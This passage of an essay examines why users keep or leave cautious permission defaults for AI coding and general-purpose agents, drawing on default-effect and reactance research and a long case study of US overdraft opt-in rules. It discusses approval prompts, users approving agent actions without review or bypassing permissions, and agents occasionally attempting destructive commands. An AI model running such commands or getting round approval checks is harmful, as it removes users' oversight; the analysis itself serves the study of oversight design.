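The survey gives some reason to doubt that she will. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people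 had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

These are associations, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable. Some developers may also prefer to watch the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Still, the figures are the opposite of what we would expect if knowing about the risks usually made people check more closely. But developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of code changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without scrutiny.

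Choosing an approval mode well requires more than knowing how to program. A developer knows what happens when a command deletes a database, but the agent's maker knows better how often the agent will try to run such a command by mistake. Counting the developers who change the default also doesn't distinguish those who change it because their agent runs in an empty container from those who change it because nothing has gone wrong in a month.

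A company could separate the three kinds of expertise by giving new users a short questionnaire and then randomly assigning them a starting mode. The questionnaire would test whether users could spot harmful commands and find the setting, and ask how much checking they wanted. If operating knowledge alone determined who switched modes, users who could find the setting would switch at similar rates regardless of how well they spotted harmful commands. To check whether those who switched had judged the risk well, the company could ask them to predict how many of the agent's next 1,000 actions they would want to stop, then have reviewers count those actions.

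### Non-technical users of general-purpose agents

General-purpose agents book travel, answer email and edit spreadsheets for people who may never have opened a settings file. These users are less likely than developers to know that an approval mode exists or what a looser one would allow. They will probably stay longer in whatever mode they start in, unless the approval prompt itself offers a way to change it. This includes permissive modes, so if a maker starts them on auto-approve, few are likely to switch to a more cautious setting.

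Less expert users probably also take the default more seriously as advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice on investments, people with less investment expertise felt noticeably more influenced by the AI than experts did. They also moved further towards its recommendations, but this difference was small and statistically significant in only some of the analyses. Non-experts may therefore differ from experts more in how influenced they feel than in what they do, which would fit the surgeons and estate agents who didn't recognise the influence on themselves.

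The number of approval prompts these users see will depend more on their task than on their job title. Anthropic rated expertise separately for each task. In its example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert at a task because she can state exactly which rules the script must enforce. She could give the agent long jobs and receive as many prompts as a programmer, without being able to tell whether the commands in them are safe. She may have the strongest reason of any user to switch from Manual to a mode in which a second model checks the commands.

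Other prompts are easier for non-technical users to judge, such as a request to send a salary spreadsheet to the wrong person or book a flight for the wrong week. If poor understanding is the main reason people approve harmful actions, non-technical users should refuse these requests more often than harmful shell commands. If fatigue is the main reason, they should approve both about equally often once they have seen enough prompts.

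Some non-technical users will also give up on the agent instead of changing the setting. In Anthropic's data, novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Those sessions ran into trouble for many reasons, and the figures don't show that approval prompts made anyone quit. But if prompts do make some novices quit, a company that looks only at active users will overestimate how willingly novices accept the cautious mode.

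## Reactance against protective defaults

A developer might find permission prompts quick and sensible and still turn them off because she resents being supervised. Psychologists call this *reactance*. In Jack Brehm's 1966 theory, people feel an urge to restore a freedom they expect to have when they see it threatened. They may do what they feel steered away from, want it more, argue against the option someone is pressing on them, or think worse of that person. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues note in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* that people react this way to subtle threats as well as obvious ones, so a default could in principle provoke reactance.

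Reactance theory applies only where people expect to be free to choose. A developer working on her own laptop probably expects to decide how her tools behave. An employee whose company has always fixed the approval mode may never have expected to choose it, so she has less to react against.

It is also unclear how much a permission prompt threatens the user's freedom, since it leaves the final decision to her. The prompt mainly limits her freedom to give the agent a job and walk away. Auto mode restores that freedom, but its checking model can block a command she wants to run. Someone who cares most about being in charge might therefore prefer Manual mode.

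### Other reasons to reject a default

Users also leave defaults because they are tired of prompts, disagree with the setting or distrust whoever chose it. These cases look much like reactance from the outside, but what would persuade a user to keep the default depends on their reason for leaving it.

| Why she leaves | What might persuade her to stay |
|---|---|
| Fatigue with prompts | Fewer or quicker prompts |
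| Disagreement with the default | Evidence that it suits her project |
| Distrust of whoever set it | Evidence that they had her interests in mind |
| Reactance | More say over the mode, or a less commanding tone |

Reactance differs from mere disagreement with a default because it may lead a user to reject even a setting she would have chosen herself.

Reactance adds a term to the condition for leaving a cautious default:

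n × c + R > m + k + H

Here *R* is the value she places on restoring her freedom, and the other terms are as before. Fatigue affects her choice through *n* × *c*, the total burden of the prompts. If a developer spends only a minute a day on prompts and thinks the cautious mode saves her more time than that in repairs, she has no reason to leave it to save effort, but a large enough *R* could still lead her to. *R* may also grow with the number of prompts if each one reminds her that someone else decided she needed supervision.

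### Defaults that backfired or lost force

Shoppers sometimes move away from a default when they suspect the seller's motives. *The Skeptical Shopper* (Brown and Krishna, 2004) reports two experiments in which the size and direction of the default effect depended on whether people thought about those motives. Brown and Krishna attribute the reversals to how shoppers interpreted the default. That is distrust, as when a customer removes a preselected upgrade because she thinks it is a bad deal. Reactance may also contribute, but the explanation doesn't require it.

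Tipping in New York taxis once looked like a better example of reactance. Passengers who pay by card see three suggested tips on a screen and can enter another amount or leave no tip. Haggag and Paci (2014) compared screens from two suppliers and found that passengers were more likely to leave no tip when the suggestions were higher. They may have resented the pressure and punished the driver.

But the two suppliers' screens also differed in layout. Hoover (2020), in *Asking for Too Much?*, separated the effect of the suggested tips from that of the layout by studying a change one supplier made in February 2011. That supplier raised its suggestions from 15%, 20% and 25% to 20%, 25% and 30% and kept the same layout, while its competitor changed nothing. Relative to the competitor's taxis, the average tip rose by about $0.58 on fares of $15 or more, and the share of passengers who left no tip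 did not change significantly. Passengers with the competitor's screen were more likely to leave no tip both before and after the change, so Hoover attributes the earlier result to differences between the screens. The estimate for zero tips is imprecise, partly because the rate was already drifting in the months before the change, but it gives little support to the idea that passengers withheld tips as punishment.

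Passengers became 13 percentage points less likely to choose a suggested amount. Before the change, about 46% of airport passengers who used the suggestions had picked 15%. Anyone who still wanted to tip 15% now had to type it in, so disagreement with the new suggestions can explain the drop. If many passengers had been retaliating, the typed amounts should also have fallen, but they did not.

Making a default more demanding can weaken its effect. Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, lowered the default temperature in an office building in winter and recorded the settings that employees chose over six weeks. A 1°C cut in the default lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average, while a 2°C cut lowered it by less.

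Reactance could explain why the smaller cut in the default temperature saved more energy than the larger one, but cold is a simpler explanation. Suppose an employee likes her office at 21°C and doesn't think a single degree is worth getting up for. She leaves a default of 20°C alone, but if the default is 19°C, she gets up and sets it to 21°C. The smaller cut then saves more energy even though she resents neither. Reactance would be more plausible if employees had turned the heating above the level they chose before the experiment. Employees who had often adjusted their thermostats beforehand were less affected by the default, but that could reflect settled preferences and practice with the controls as easily as a dislike of interference.

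People can also ignore a default they find suspicious without rebelling against it. In *Nudges for People Who Think*, Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto asked people to choose a temperature on an imaginary thermostat preset to anything from 14°C to 32°C. The choices had no systematic relation to the preset. If participants had been rebelling, a very low preset should have pushed their choices up and a very high one should have pushed them down. They mostly talked about comfort and cost, and many suspected a trick, especially when the preset was extreme.

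A field experiment in student housing comes closer to the repeated interruptions of an approval prompt. *Nudgeable, to a degree* (2025) covers 566 dorm rooms at the University of Delaware, where researchers varied both the default temperature and how often the thermostat went back to it. Residents' views of the experiment were neutral to slightly positive on average, even though the thermostat kept undoing their choices. The default still affected temperatures, mainly because residents had to keep changing the setting back, were worried about other people's comfort, or didn't understand the thermostat.

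Some residents kept the default thermostat setting because they thought they couldn't change it. Brehm's theory predicts little reactance from them, because they didn't believe they had that freedom to lose. A developer who knows about the other approval modes could react more strongly. Residents also had to reset the thermostat to leave the default, whereas a developer has to answer prompts for as long as they keep it.

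None of these cases clearly shows reactance. In *Nudges that fail*, Sunstein (2017) emphasises two other reasons why defaults fail, namely strong existing preferences and successful persuasion by parties who want people to choose something else. He also lists reactance but says it appears to be rare.

### Telling people that a default is steering them

If people resist defaults once they notice them, a warning should weaken or reverse their effect. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with hypothetical advance directives, documents that state what medical care people would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The form preselected either accepting life-prolonging treatments or refusing them in favour of comfort. Some participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form, and others only afterwards. The table shows how often they chose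 comfort, averaged over five treatments.

| Preselected answer | No warning | Warned first |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Prolonging life | 30.2% | 41.2% |
| Default effect | 17 points | 10 points |

The warning weakened the default effect without removing it. The individual results also count against reactance. Reactance should have made people under the comfort default less likely to choose comfort, but the warned group chose it slightly more often. Most participants favoured comfort as a general goal, so the warning may have led them to think harder about what they wanted.

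Another possible explanation for the weaker effect is that participants had less reason to treat their default as advice once the warning told them that other people's forms had the opposite answers preselected. Participants who learned about the defaults only after making their choices then filled in a blank form, and an 11-point difference remained between the default groups. They could easily have changed their answers, but few seem to have done so. The choices were hypothetical and the participants were unusually well educated, so people making real medical decisions might respond differently.

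Bruns and colleagues used real money and measured reactance directly. They gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much of it they would contribute to a climate fund. Four of the five groups saw a preselected contribution of €8, and three of those groups also saw a note about it. One group read that the default might influence their decision, another read that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, and the third read both.

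| What students saw | Average contribution | Chose exactly €8 |
|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | 0% |
| Default | €3.24 | 20% |
| Default and note on its influence | €2.49 | 7% |
| Default and note on its purpose | €2.92 | 15% |
| Default and both notes | €2.85 | 17% |

Differences among the four default groups were not statistically significant. The lower figures for the note on influence are consistent with reactance, but each group had only about 40 students, and the version published in 2018 does not show the dip. In *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, Lemken (2021) gives the 2018 version's averages as €1.82 with no default, €2.95 with an unexplained default and about €3 with either note. Of the 61 default studies in Lemken's review, four compared disclosed and undisclosed defaults, and three of those found similar effects for both.

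After choosing, the students in Rotterdam rated how far the default had threatened their freedom, manipulated them or made them angry. Notes explaining the default did not raise these ratings. Bruns and colleagues also used a 14-item questionnaire to measure how prone each student generally was to reactance, and the more prone students did not respond differently to the notes. This is evidence that explaining a default adds little reactance. It doesn't show how much reactance the default itself caused, because the researchers did not compare these ratings with those of students who saw no default.

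A conference poster provides contrary evidence. Chew (2023) found that people reported more reactance when they learned of a default that conflicted with their own preference than when there was no default. Those who reported more reactance were also more interested in learning how to record their own wishes for medical care. This result may depend on the conflict. Most of Loewenstein and colleagues' participants already leaned towards comfort, and the Rotterdam students may have approved of the climate fund, so neither group had as much to resist. But Chew's comparison doesn't separate the effect of having a default from the effect of facing an unwanted outcome. Disagreement with the outcome could explain people's interest in recording a choice, and some of the reactance measured by the questionnaire may have been displeasure at the outcome.

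### Defaults, recommendations and mandates

Brehm's theory implies that more forceful interventions should provoke more reactance. Consistent with this, Bruns and Perino (2023), in *The role of autonomy and reactance for nudging*, found that people felt a default threatened their freedom more than a recommendation of the same action did, but less than a mandate.

*Point at, nudge, or push private provision of a public good?* (Bruns and Perino, 2021) compared defaults, recommendations and compulsory minimum contributions to climate protection in an online experiment. All three made people more likely to choose the promoted amount, but the paper found no evidence that defaults or recommendations changed the average contribution. According to Bruns (2019), in *Environmental Policy*, the default could reduce contributions from highly motivated people compared with either a recommendation or a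 compulsory minimum.

If a sense of threatened freedom had caused that reduction, the compulsory minimum should have discouraged these people at least as much. They may instead have taken the preset amount as enough and given less than they had planned, which would mean the default influenced them rather than provoked resistance. This argument is only suggestive because it combines evidence about feelings from one paper with evidence about behaviour from another.

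An agent's maker can recommend Manual mode, make it the default, or let a company administrator lock users into it. Bruns and Perino's ordering predicts that developers will resent the lock most, but they can't respond by changing the mode. They might instead approve every request without reading it or switch to a different agent, and a count of users in Manual would not reveal either response.

### A test of reactance against fatigue

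Complaints about prompts are poor evidence of reactance because fatigue can also cause them. The practitioner who told Salerno and colleagues about having to click every ten seconds may have resented the supervision or only the clicking. Half of the ratings that Bruns and colleagues used have a similar problem, since they cover feelings such as anger, irritation and annoyance, which fatigue also produces. The other half, about pressure and threats to freedom, would be more useful for studying agent users. Surveys of how often developers skim or approve prompts don't separate reactance from fatigue either. Anthropic's test measured whether paid testers caught a dangerous command, not why people leave an approval mode.

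An experiment could separate them by varying the tone and number of prompts independently. A company would recruit developers whose agents usually take at least 40 actions a day that need approval, and start them all in a cautious mode. It would ask half the developers to review about 10 of those actions a day and the other half about 40, with a second model checking the rest.

Within each half, the company would randomly assign each developer one of two prompts. The neutral prompt would read "The agent wants to run this command. Allow it?" and the commanding one "You must review this command. The agent may not continue without your approval." Both prompts describe the same rule. Half the developers with each wording would also see a line saying they can change the approval mode at any time. Everyone would practise changing the mode at the start, so the line would remind developers of this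 freedom without teaching them how to use it.

| Change | If fatigue drives people out | If reactance drives people out |
|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts a day instead of 10 | Many more leave | Few more leave |
| Commanding wording | Little change | More leave |
| Reminder that they can change the mode | Little change | Fewer leave |

The last row best distinguishes reactance from other explanations. Reminding people that a setting is optional should normally lead more of them to change it, so fewer people changing it would be hard to explain without reactance. An increase would be harder to interpret, because the reminder could overcome inertia in some developers while reducing reactance in others.

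The timing of departures would also help distinguish fatigue from reactance. If developers typically lose patience after about 200 prompts, those who see 40 a day should leave the default after five days and those who see 10 a day after twenty. Reactance should cause more departures in the first day or two, when developers discover the restriction, and the commanding wording should speed them up at either number of prompts. Departures that track the number of prompts would count against reactance as the main cause, but they would not prove fatigue, since each prompt also reminds developers that the setting exists.

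Random assignment would spread disagreement with the default and distrust of the maker evenly across the groups, but the wording could still change what developers believe. "You must review this command" might make the agent sound more dangerous, which would give developers a reason to keep the default and so mask some reactance. It might also make the company seem more concerned with its own liability. The company should therefore ask developers how often they expect the agent to make a serious mistake and why they think the prompts exist. It could measure general proneness to reactance some weeks before the trial, so that those questions don't prompt developers to think about reactance during it.

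With 100 developers in each of the design's eight combinations, every comparison in the table would be between two groups of 400. That would give a good chance of detecting a rise in departures from 40% to 50%. Testing whether tone matters more when prompts are frequent would take about four times as many developers to detect a difference of the same size.

The company should also record which mode people choose when they leave the default. Auto mode should satisfy most developers who are tired of prompts, but those who resent being overruled may bypass permissions altogether. Some developers will do that for speed, so the choice alone would be weak evidence of reactance. The evidence would be stronger if the commanding wording led more developers to choose bypass mode even at ten prompts a day.

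## How banks moved customers out of the overdraft default

In 2010, American regulators set a protective overdraft default for bank customers, but many of the people they most wanted to protect soon left it. Banks lost fees when customers stayed in the default, so they worked to move them out of it. That explains why customers left without needing to invoke reactance.

An overdraft happens when a customer spends more than she has in her account and the bank covers the difference. Before 2010, most American banks did this at their discretion and charged a fee each time. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) calls this a low-risk, high-cost loan. Banks cover overdrafts mainly for customers with regular deposits, turn down about a third of overdraft transactions, and repay themselves from the next deposit.

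Willis cites a federal study of banks in 2006 that found a median fee of $27 and a median debit card overdraft of about $20. If the customer repays the $20 after a week, the annual interest rate is:

(27 ÷ 20) × (365 ÷ 7) × 100 ≈ 7,040%

Many banks also offered an overdraft line of credit, typically at 18% a year, which would have cost her about 7 cents. A transfer from a linked savings account typically cost $5. An annual rate makes a small, short loan look dramatic, since nobody borrows $20 this way for a whole year, but the customer still pays more than she borrowed. The example is realistic. *Data Point* (2014), published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), reports that the median debit card purchase that led to a fee was $24, and that 76% of customers who overdrew were back in credit within a week.

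In the 2006 study, the 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of these fees. Most people don't expect to overdraw, so they rarely compare overdraft fees when they choose a bank. As a result, competition does little to bring the fees down.

### The 2010 rule

Since the summer of 2010, a bank has needed a customer's agreement before charging her for an overdraft on a cash-machine withdrawal or a one-off debit card purchase. If she does nothing, the bank normally declines the transaction at no charge. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the rule, left out cheques and regular payments because consumers told it they wanted their rent and mortgage payments to go through. A bounced cheque also usually brings a charge from the payee.

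Banks and regulators say a customer who agrees to overdraft coverage is "opting in", while Willis says the customer is "opting out" of the default.

The Board modelled the rule on automatic enrolment in pensions. It cited research on retirement plans and reasoned that consumers would probably keep whatever default it set. It hoped to reduce fees, especially for people who overdrew repeatedly, and it expected banks to look for ways around the rule. Banks therefore had to describe coverage in a separate notice, get the customer's explicit consent, and send a confirmation explaining that the customer could withdraw it. They also had to give customers who kept the default the same account terms as everyone else.

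### Who agreed to coverage

The CFPB (2013) collected figures from a group of large banks. The table divides their accounts by the number of overdrafts in the first half of 2010, including payments the bank returned unpaid. The last two columns show how average fees per account changed between the first and second halves of the year.

| Overdrafts, January to June 2010 | Share of accounts | Agreed by end of 2010 | Fees if agreed | Fees if not |
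|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 1 to 3 | 10.3% | 27.1% | +$28 | −$20 |
| 4 to 10 | 5.6% | 34.6% | +$6 | −$114 |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% | −$107 | −$453 |
| All accounts | 100% | 15.2% | +$8 | −$12 |

About 85% of accounts stayed in the default, close to the 86% of employees who were plan members under automatic enrolment in Madrian and Shea's study. The comparison makes the overdraft rule look more effective than it was, because four in five accounts had no overdrafts in the first half of the year and their owners had little at stake. Among the heaviest overdrafters, whom the Board most wanted to help, nearly half left the default within months.

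New customers later became more likely to agree to coverage. By the end of 2011, 22% of the accounts opened that year had coverage, compared with 16% of all accounts, and at some of the banks the rate for new accounts passed 50% in 2012. Trade associations reported widely different rates. One for community banks reported an average of about 60% among members that offered coverage, while another association reported 16%.

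The default did help people who kept it. Fees fell by 63% for heavy overdrafters who didn't agree to coverage. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since an unusually bad six months tends to be followed by a better one. The CFPB therefore subtracts the smaller fall among heavy overdrafters who did agree, which leaves a saving of about $347 over six months. Even that could be too high if the people who agreed expected to overdraw more than those who didn't.

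Across all accounts, fees fell by 45% for customers who kept the default and rose by 8% for those who agreed. These percentages and the dollar amounts in the table imply that total fees fell by roughly a quarter. They also imply that the 15% of customers who agreed paid about 40% of all fees before the rule and more than half afterwards.

These estimates cover only accounts that stayed open throughout 2010, and some banks changed their fee policies that year for other reasons. Willis cites an industry estimate that total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, but that includes fees on cheques, which the rule did not cover. She judges that the default failed dramatically for frequent overdrafters. "Dramatically" seems too strong for these banks, where more than half of that group kept the default and saved money, but the result was far from what the Board had expected.

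### How banks removed the causes of stickiness

Willis argues that banks removed or reversed each of the usual reasons people keep a default. She relies mostly on marketing material, press reports, surveys, and accounts from customers and bank staff. This is good evidence of what some banks did, but it can't show how many customers each tactic moved.

Inertia keeps people in a default only while they can ignore the choice. The rule allowed banks to require an answer from anyone who opened an account, so new customers had to choose. Some banks did the same to existing customers by blocking online banking until they clicked to accept or decline. The CFPB thinks new customers probably agreed more often because of the conversation at account opening. To discourage procrastination, some banks presented the rule's starting date as a deadline, and one credit union headed its letter "Urgent notice"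 and asked for an immediate response.

Banks made it easy to agree to overdraft coverage. They sent customers stamped cards with a box to tick, put a button on cash-machine screens, and had employees approach customers in branches. On the form for a new account, customers ticked the same number of boxes to accept coverage as to decline it, so keeping the default was no easier than leaving it.

Keeping the default could take repeated effort. Customers who declined coverage kept receiving letters, emails and on-screen offers, and frequent overdrafters also got phone calls. The offers stopped once they agreed. In a survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group that campaigns against overdraft fees, almost half of those who said they had agreed to coverage said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. People don't always remember their reasons accurately, and the group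 had an interest in the answer. Still, the finding suggests that banks had made the default a source of repeated interruptions.

Some banks also rewarded customers for agreeing. One let them make a purchase and deposit the money for it by the end of the same day, while warning customers who had not agreed to make deposits well in advance. Willis considers this a clear breach of the requirement to offer equal terms.

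Banks also used the endowment effect against the default. The Board had let them collect agreements before the rule took effect, when existing customers still had coverage, so refusing meant losing it. One bank's leaflet told customers to "STAY PROTECTED". A bank employee said that almost everybody would agree after hearing that agreeing would keep their account exactly the same. Nearly three years after the rule began, another bank's website still described coverage as a feature that customers already had and could keep for free.

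The order of the options probably helped too. Banks described the benefits of coverage first and put "yes" above "no", reversing the order on the Board's model form. In the light bulb experiments by Dinner and colleagues, people's choices depended heavily on which option they thought about first.

The default was unlikely to work as advice, because customers often couldn't tell which option was the default. Even the Board's model form didn't say what would happen to someone who ticked neither of its two boxes. One bank told customers that accepting coverage took effect immediately but declining it could take two business days, which made coverage look like the default. Others wrote that most of their members preferred to have coverage. Customers had good reason to discount that advice, since it suited the banks, but players in Altmann and colleagues' card game didn't allow enough for the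 selfish motives of the person who set the default.

Present bias helped the banks because coverage offered immediate peace of mind, while any fees came later. Marketing often described coverage as free, meaning that it cost nothing until customers used it. They might not learn of a fee until their monthly statement arrived. In a 2012 survey by the Pew Center on the States, a research organisation, 90% of people who had paid an overdraft fee in the previous year said they had overdrawn by mistake.

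#### Confusion about what the rule covered

Many customers agreed because of mistaken beliefs. Nearly two-thirds of those in one survey said they wanted to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the rule didn't affect. 60% said they wanted to avoid a charge when the bank declined their debit card, although no such charge existed.

These mistakes were easy to make. Some banks called their debit cards "check cards", and both the bank and the merchant can charge for a bounced cheque. Coverage also went by names such as "Courtesy Pay", "Account Protector" and "Bounce Protection". Some marketing encouraged the confusion by promising to protect customers from the cost of declined transactions.

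In the Pew survey, more than half of customers who had paid a fee on a cash-machine or one-off debit card overdraft believed they had never agreed to coverage, and another 8% weren't sure. Some may have forgotten a box they ticked two years earlier, or misremembered which kind of payment caused the fee. Others may have agreed without realising it. One woman reported that when she phoned her bank about something else, the employee added coverage as a favour without asking her.

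The CFPB's figures suggest that the banks' behaviour affected how many customers agreed. At the two banks with the highest rates, an average of 66% of heavy overdrafters agreed, compared with 16% at the two with the lowest. Different banks attract different customers, but that alone probably doesn't explain a fourfold gap.

### Whether heavy overdrafters wanted the credit

Heavy overdrafters might have agreed more often because they found coverage useful. They had paid the fees many times, so they knew what coverage cost. Someone who needs petrol to get to work might gladly pay $27 if her card would otherwise be declined. On this view, the default worked as it should, because people with little need for coverage kept the default while those with a strong preference for coverage opted out of it. The Mercatus Center's *CFPB Study of Overdraft Program* argues that the CFPB can't conclude that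 overdrafts harm consumers until it has considered their economic benefits and what other credit people could get.

Willis replies by citing the Pew survey, in which more than three-quarters of people who had overdrawn in the previous year said they would rather have a debit card purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. Even among those who had overdrawn more than ten times, over half said the same. She also cites transaction records showing that most people have cheaper money available on the day they overdraw, such as unused credit on a card or savings in another account.

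The survey is better evidence about overdrafters in general than about the heaviest users. If only a little over half of the heaviest users preferred a refusal, more than 40% may have preferred coverage or had no view, and 45% of heavy overdrafters at the CFPB's banks agreed to coverage. The totals could match people's preferences fairly well, even if some individuals ended up with the wrong option. However, the two groups are not quite comparable, because Pew interviewed people two years after the rule began, when customers with coverage had more opportunities to overdraw and so were more likely to be among the heaviest users. Pew also asked about purchases in general, without distinguishing coffee from medicine.

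The $347 saved by keeping the default has a similar weakness as evidence, because it doesn't count the inconvenience of a declined card or the price of borrowing elsewhere. Willis accepts that how banks obtained agreement doesn't show whether the customers who agreed were worse off. Customers' mistaken beliefs about cheques and card charges are stronger evidence against the banks, because a customer who agrees in order to avoid a charge that doesn't exist isn't expressing a preference for credit.

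### Leaving a default without knowing much about it

In the formula for leaving a default, *k*, the mental work of choosing something else, counts as a reason to stay. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, point out that people can skip this work and leave anyway. When information is hard to get, a person may act on whatever impression she already has instead. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call this *uninformed opt-out* and expect it to be common where leaving takes a single click but understanding the choice takes hours.

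In a hypothetical example, finding out what overdraft coverage is likely to cost would take a customer $60 worth of effort. She assumes she will overdraw only in an emergency and guesses that the reassurance is worth $30 a year. If she insisted on doing the research before agreeing, she would never agree, because the effort would outweigh the gain she expected. But she only has to tick a box, so she agrees based on her guess. If she then overdraws three times a year at $27 each time, she pays $81 a year for coverage she valued at $30.

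Making a choice harder to understand may therefore weaken a default. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that a default is sticky when the steps for opting out are laborious, but not when the information needed to choose is hard to get or understand. This can be true even though mental effort appeared to keep employees at their starting rate in the Afghan savings trial. Those employees had no strong impression of which rate would suit them and nobody urging them to choose one, so they had nothing to act on without a calculation. The bank customers could act on the bank's description of overdraft coverage.

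Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also use pensions as an example. They report that about 60% of employees opted out of a default of saving nothing, and a similar share opted out of a default of 3% of pay, although few had worked out their lifetime income and needs. An employee's rough impression that saving nothing is too little will often be right, but a rough impression is more dangerous when it comes from a company that profits from the decision.

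### Four conditions for failure

Willis calls a default slippery if it holds fewer people than it was meant to. She expects a protective default to be slippery under four conditions:

- a company opposes the default strongly enough to pay for getting people out of it
- the company can reach people at a time when they are able to leave
- people find the choice confusing
- people have no clear preference beforehand

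Confusion and weak preferences also help explain why so many people stay in pension defaults. Employees understand their retirement plans about as poorly as bank customers understand overdrafts. People like this are easy to influence, so whether they stay in a default depends on who is influencing them. Employers and pension providers generally want employees to stay in the plan, while banks wanted customers to leave the default.

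A rule for credit cards shows how much the profit matters. Card companies also need a customer's agreement before charging her for exceeding her credit limit, and they too opposed the default. But the law in practice limited the fees to $35 a month per customer. Most card companies decided this was too little to justify a marketing campaign, and some dropped the fees entirely.

In Sweden, fund companies moved people out of a default without controlling the form used to choose a fund. The government's new pension scheme put people in a low-cost fund unless they picked another. Fund companies advertised heavily, and those with the most expensive funds did especially well at attracting people. The government had also encouraged everyone to choose for themselves, which removed any implied recommendation to stay in the default.

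People with clear preferences are less influenced by both the default and the banks' campaign against it. In one experiment, low-income Americans were no more likely to save part of their tax refund when saving was the default, probably because they had already planned how to spend it. Willis suggests that bank employees have overdraft coverage on their own accounts only if they want it.

Her examples fit the four conditions, but she chose them to illustrate the argument, and no study has varied the conditions one at a time. The examples also don't show how strong the opposition must be. The banks the CFPB studied all had customers who could generate overdraft fees, yet some banks persuaded very few of those customers to opt in.

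### Willis's remedies and their limits

Willis considers many ways to strengthen a protective default and finds a serious difficulty with each.

| Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Ban forced choices, so that doing nothing keeps the default | Many heavy overdrafters probably left even where they could have ignored the choice |
| Require equal terms and equal marketing for everyone | Banks might withdraw useful features, and courts might strike down limits on marketing |
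| Charge for leaving, or require a class or test first | This also deters people who would benefit from leaving |
| Make people try the default for some months | People with an urgent need for the alternative have to wait |
| Show the fee before each overdraft | People may learn to click past the warning |
| Have a government registry or an adviser handle the choice | Advisers are expensive, and banks could lead customers straight to the registry |
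| Advertise the default publicly | Banks are better at marketing than governments |

The warning before each overdraft looks more promising than most of the others, because it tells customers the fee while they can still avoid it. One industry consultant expected so few people to continue past such a warning that it would effectively end the service. Some banks already ask customers to agree to each overdraft at their own cash machines. But Willis expects other banks to respond with a box that customers tick at every purchase, and eventually tick without thinking.

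American free-speech law is a larger obstacle to several remedies. Courts allow the government to restrict truthful advertising only if the restriction directly reduces a real harm and goes no further than necessary. A ban on a slogan such as "STAY PROTECTED" would be hard to defend because the slogan might persuade customers who would gain by agreeing as well as those who would lose. Requiring banks to add warnings is legally easier, but the warnings would probably have little effect.

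Willis concludes that regulators who face determined opposition should usually regulate the product directly. For overdrafts, that could mean limiting the size or number of fees. Such limits would also reduce banks' incentive to push customers out of the default, as similar limits did for credit cards. Willis acknowledges that cheaper coverage would suit more people, so more customers might stay in the default just as fewer had reason to.

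### From consent to a cap on fees, and back

Overdraft income fell much further after 2020, when some banks changed what they charged, than it had after the 2010 rule changed the default. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress Repeals CFPB's Overdraft Rule* (2025) reports that banks' revenue from overdrafts and returned payments dropped by nearly 50% between 2020 and 2023, as some banks lowered their fees, introduced grace periods or stopped charging. The default stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the drop. The pandemic and pressure from regulators may also have contributed, and the figures don't separate their effects from those of the banks' own decisions.

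A small share of customers still paid most of the overdraft fees. In later CFPB data, about 9% of accounts paid 79% of overdraft and returned-payment fees, and their owners overdrew more than ten times a year. Under former director Rohit Chopra, the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo, Regions Bank and Navy Federal Credit Union to pay a total of about $491 million over their overdraft practices. That total covers overdraft problems in general, so it is a poor measure of how strictly the CFPB enforced the rules on customer consent.

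In December 2024, the CFPB took roughly the direct approach that Willis had favoured. Under its new rule, banks and credit unions with at least $10 billion in assets could limit the overdraft fee to $5, charge only enough to cover their costs, or treat overdrafts as loans and give customers the same disclosures as other borrowers. The CFPB expected the rule to save consumers up to $5 billion a year. Banking groups sued, arguing that the rule exceeded the CFPB's powers and would push customers towards payday loans. Research from the New York Federal Reserve suggested that fee caps could cause low-income people to lose their accounts, because banks would earn less from serving them.

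The cap never took effect. In spring 2025 Congress voted to overturn it, and President Trump signed the repeal on 9 May, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Repeals of CFPB Overdraft, Digital Payment Rules* (2025). The American Bankers Association had campaigned for the repeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *With Trump signing repeal of CFPB overdraft rule, ABA to drop lawsuit* (2025). Unless Congress passes a new law, the CFPB can't issue another rule in substantially the same form. The repeal did not affect the requirement for customers' agreement.

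This is a problem for Willis's preferred remedy, because a company that can't talk its customers out of a fee cap can still lobby against the cap. The banks' opposition made the 2010 default less effective and helped remove the 2024 rule altogether.

Overdraft fees have since risen again. Gandel and Gillison (2026) report in *US bank overdraft fees jump 9% to four-year high, data shows* that American banks collected $1.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 9.4% more than in the previous quarter. The cap on fees was repealed before it took effect, so the repeal didn't remove an existing limit, though it may have made banks less cautious about charging. Economists told Gandel and Gillison that the increase could be an early sign of strain on household budgets. Overdrafts and cuts to the CFPB's staff and budget were campaign issues for the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November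 2026 and could now try to pass a limit on fees.

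## What agent usage records show

Seven influences could keep users in a cautious approval default or lead them to switch, and each should produce a different pattern in usage records. One is pressure from the agent's maker, through offers and recommendations to switch like those that banks sent to customers who had kept the overdraft default.

| Influence | Effect on the cautious default | Who it affects most | Pattern that would show it |
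|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Holds | People who see few prompts | Departures follow the number of prompts seen |
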